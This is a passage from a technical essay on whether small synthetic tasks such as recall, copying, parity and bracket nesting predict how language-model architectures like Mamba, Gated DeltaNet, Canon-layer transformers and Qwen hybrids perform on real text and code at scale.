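Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to turn small tasks into such a predictor in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They scored 21 architectures on six tasks. Three were forms of recall, including the multi-query version from *Zoology*, and the others were selective copying, memorising fixed pairs, and compression, in which the model encodes a sequence as one vector from which a small network must recover every token.

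They took more care than is usual to make the comparison fair. Each model had two blocks, and the models without attention all had the same total state size, since a larger memory helps with recall whatever the architecture. They tested each task at several levels of difficulty, using longer inputs, larger vocabularies or fewer training examples, and trained every architecture with six combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

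Poli and colleagues then trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights on the Pile. For each amount of computation, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the best perplexity each architecture could reach. This avoids comparing one architecture at its ideal size with another at a poor one.

The small tasks did predict improvements to a given design. Poli and colleagues improved Hyena in four steps by splitting its memory into heads, alternating its layers with attention layers, and adding two kinds of specialised sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. Average accuracy on the small tasks was linearly correlated with the best perplexity on the Pile at every compute budget. Higher accuracy also went with lower perplexity when they compared Mamba with a version that included attention layers. The resulting designs had up to 20%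 lower perplexity than the best existing ones with the same amount of computation.

The clearest correlation comes from successive versions of one design, while comparisons between families of architecture were noisier. This correlation is therefore better evidence that the tasks can guide improvements to a design than that they can identify the best family. The memorisation task had no predictive value because almost every architecture did about equally well on it.

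The ranking at scale can also change with the form of the data. When Poli and colleagues trained models on individual bytes instead of pieces of words, the transformer did worse than Hyena and Mamba at every compute budget. An architecture's score on the six tasks doesn't depend on how the text is tokenized, so a single ranking from those tasks can't match both the byte and word-piece results.

The study provides good evidence that results on small tests of recall and copying carry over. It provides no such evidence for ListOps, Pathfinder or running sums, because none of its six tasks involves nesting, connected curves or state tracking.

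*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) compared the scores of 20 question-answering approaches from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks. It measured concurrence, or how similarly two benchmarks rank the approaches. Benchmarks written by people gave similar rankings, even when their questions and passages were quite different. Smaller samples of these benchmarks also gave rankings similar to those of the full versions, as did some program-generated benchmarks, such as those made by blanking out words in a passage.

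This shows that a test needn't look natural to rank models sensibly. But the approaches spanned four years in which pretraining transformed the field, so the best were far ahead of the worst. Almost any reasonable test would rank a strong pretrained model above a network from 2016. Competing architectures today often differ by a point or less, and a test that detects large differences may still rank such close models incorrectly.

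### Synthetic pretraining instead of small real runs

A researcher without an industrial budget can pretrain a modest model on real text, but the results may not be reliable. In *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers*, a 2025 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu argued that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures at this scale, about 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. If two runs of the same design can differ as much as runs of two different designs, a single run of each doesn't show which design is better.

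Allen-Zhu pretrained models on artificial data with a separate controlled test for each skill, such as reasoning, knowledge or handling hierarchical structure. These tests revealed differences between architectures in models with fewer than 100 million weights. He used the tests to develop Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors of nearby tokens. With these layers, a transformer with no position encoding matched one that used rotary encoding, and a simple form of linear attention matched stronger linear models such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

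The idea is consistent with results on the Long Range Arena, where much of the gain from self-pretraining transformers came from their learning to attend to neighbouring tokens. A Canon layer connects those tokens from the start. But on real text at the smaller scale, the benefit of Canon layers was generally hard to see, so a researcher who relied on that comparison might have discarded them.

The November 2026 follow-up, *Canon Layers at Scale where Synthetic Pretraining Resonates in Reality*, tested these predictions on models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. It reports that the predictions largely held. Canon layers consistently improved transformers, and simple gated linear attention with Canon layers matched Gated DeltaNet and outperformed Mamba-2.

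This is the best evidence so far that synthetic comparisons can carry over, because the predictions came before the large runs and concerned different families of architecture. It is a little weaker because the same research programme designed the tasks, the layers and the follow-up. The linear models in the large runs also had improved output gates, a change prompted by the synthetic tests, so the second study wasn't simply a larger repeat of the first.

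### How recent designs used synthetic tests

Companies that release models have more ways to test a design, and they use small tasks in different ways. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used them to evaluate Kimi Linear, its 2025 model, which replaces many attention layers with a delta-rule mechanism. The mechanism has a separate forget gate for each channel instead of one for the whole memory, so parts of the memory can fade at different rates. Kimi Linear's evaluation tested reversing a sequence and operating several stacks at once, and Zuhri and colleagues adopted the multiple-stack task for Tasklets. In Tasklets, copying tasks such as reversal separated the linear designs much better than a single-stack task did.

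*Mamba-3* used state tracking as a reason to change the architecture, bringing complex numbers back to the state update to increase what the model could compute, despite their poor record on language. Multiplying a stored value by a complex number of length 1 can rotate it by any angle. To compute a sum modulo 10, the model can rotate the value by a tenth of a circle for every unit, so 7 followed by 5 gives twelve tenths of a turn, which ends at the same position as two tenths. The order of these rotations doesn't affect the result, whereas swapping cups in a different order usually leaves them in a different arrangement. A model that relies only on these rotations can therefore keep a running sum but not follow arbitrary rearrangements.

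There is much more evidence from real data for Gated DeltaNet. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares three versions of a model with 25 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used full attention in one layer out of four and either a 128-token sliding window or Gated DeltaNet in the rest. All three were trained on 480 billion tokens. Across nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and code, the average scores were 49.9 for full attention, 51.2 for the sliding-window hybrid and 53.8 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine.

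A hybrid using Qwen's version of Gated DeltaNet beat full attention. This agrees with earlier work by Poli and colleagues, who found that hybrid designs did better than single-mechanism ones on small synthetic tasks, and whose language models did best with attention in about a quarter of the layers. It doesn't agree with state-tracking scores, because Qwen's version keeps its write gate between 0 and 1, the range in which a small model failed at parity.

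*On Subquadratic Architectures* directly tests whether a wider range, which allows negative factors, helps on code. The researchers replaced each attention layer in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight transformer, with a linear mechanism and a 512-token sliding window running side by side. They then trained the new model to imitate the original. The table compares each mechanism's parity score, from the small models described earlier, with the large model's average over four sets of programming problems.

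| Linear mechanism | Parity at length 128 | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, linear layers only | 0.013 | 0.768 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.060 | 0.755 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative factors allowed | 1.000 | 0.756 |

The change that raised the parity score from near zero to perfect improved the programming average by 0.001. Of the three models, the one with the best code results had the lowest parity score. Parity may still matter for some real task, but either these programming problems didn't depend on it or the models found another way to solve them.

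The same study trained hybrid models of 400 million weights from scratch, mostly on code. The best was the version of xLSTM with some nonlinear recurrent layers, which is also the one that handles state tracking. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each model had 64 attempts per problem. The xLSTM version led the next model by 1.43 percentage points after 20 billion tokens and 0.90 after 100 billion, where one point is less than two problems. On five tests of reasoning and common sense, its average lead was under 0.1 points in both runs. The gaps between these kinds of model were far wider on the small state-tracking tasks.

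The gap also narrowed with scale in time-series forecasting. At 10 million weights, xLSTM had an error of 0.733, against 0.767 for the runner-up, Mamba-2. At 80 million weights, the two were level on this measure, and Mamba-2 was slightly ahead on another. This narrowing would be expected if larger models can work around a missing built-in ability, but the study has only a few data points at each scale.

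Some weaknesses that matter in use appear only after pretraining. The Qwen Team found that removing the position code from the full-attention layers made little difference during pretraining, but the finished model much more often failed to stop writing. In another experiment, each block read only the two most useful of four parallel streams of information. Pretraining loss and benchmarks barely changed, but quality clearly fell after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. If such problems can go unnoticed even in large pretraining runs, training a small model for seven minutes on a stack task is unlikely to reveal them.

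Generated tasks are still useful late in development for testing full-size models. The Qwen Team used RULER, a suite of generated long-document problems, to choose the settings of a sparse attention mechanism that reads only the most relevant parts of the context. They also used MRCR, which asks for one of several similar items in a long conversation. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, full and sparse attention both scored above 99.8% on RULER, so it could not distinguish them. At 512,000 tokens on MRCR, full attention scored 30.7% and sparse attention 40.5%. These tests are closer to real use than a small network's recall score because they measure the model people will use, after training on real text.

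### How often the tested structure occurs

A small task can predict real performance only if the ability it measures affects enough real tokens, as the recall calculation in *Zoology* shows. If a skill is needed for one token in a thousand, and one architecture's loss is 2 points higher on those tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.002, which most comparisons would treat as a tie. But average loss doesn't fully measure usefulness. In the Qwen experiments, one change to how layers pass on information lowered the loss by just 0.002 and raised the benchmark average by almost two points. A rare ability may therefore matter a good deal for particular tasks even when it barely affects perplexity.

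Ordinary language requires little memory for nested structure. The demanding case is centre-embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as in "The bridge that the flood that nobody predicted destroyed has reopened." The reader has to remember that "the bridge" and "the flood" still need verbs. In 2007 the linguist Fred Karlsson analysed 119 genuine examples of clauses embedded more than once in this way, from seven European languages. The deepest written examples had three levels, and multiple embedding was practically absent from speech. Clauses added at the end of a sentence can go on for longer, but they leave less unfinished material to remember.

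Tracking three levels of nesting takes little memory, so an architecture with a stack has few chances to show its advantage on text of this kind. This may partly explain why transformers could do badly on ListOps and still do well on language. It also supports Yao and colleagues' view that brackets of limited depth are the relevant case for natural language.

Code goes deeper. This expression is unremarkable in Python:

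`round(sum(max(row[0], 1) for row in data) / len(data), 2)`

Four brackets are open when the model reaches the 0, one more level than Karlsson found in any sentence. The line may sit inside a loop inside a function, which adds levels, and data files can nest much further. A program also contains names that the model has to connect with their definitions, and variables whose values change from line to line. These are good reasons to test code separately from prose. The xLSTM comparison did this, but it measured the share of problems solved, not accuracy at each depth.

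Nesting in code still poses a different problem from ListOps. To write the line above, a model has to close each bracket in the right order and choose sensible functions, but it doesn't have to calculate the result, which the computer does. Bracket languages test something closer to this skill than ListOps does. Evaluation matters when someone asks the model what a program will print or why it gives the wrong answer, but a model that can write out the intermediate values or run the code doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one pass.
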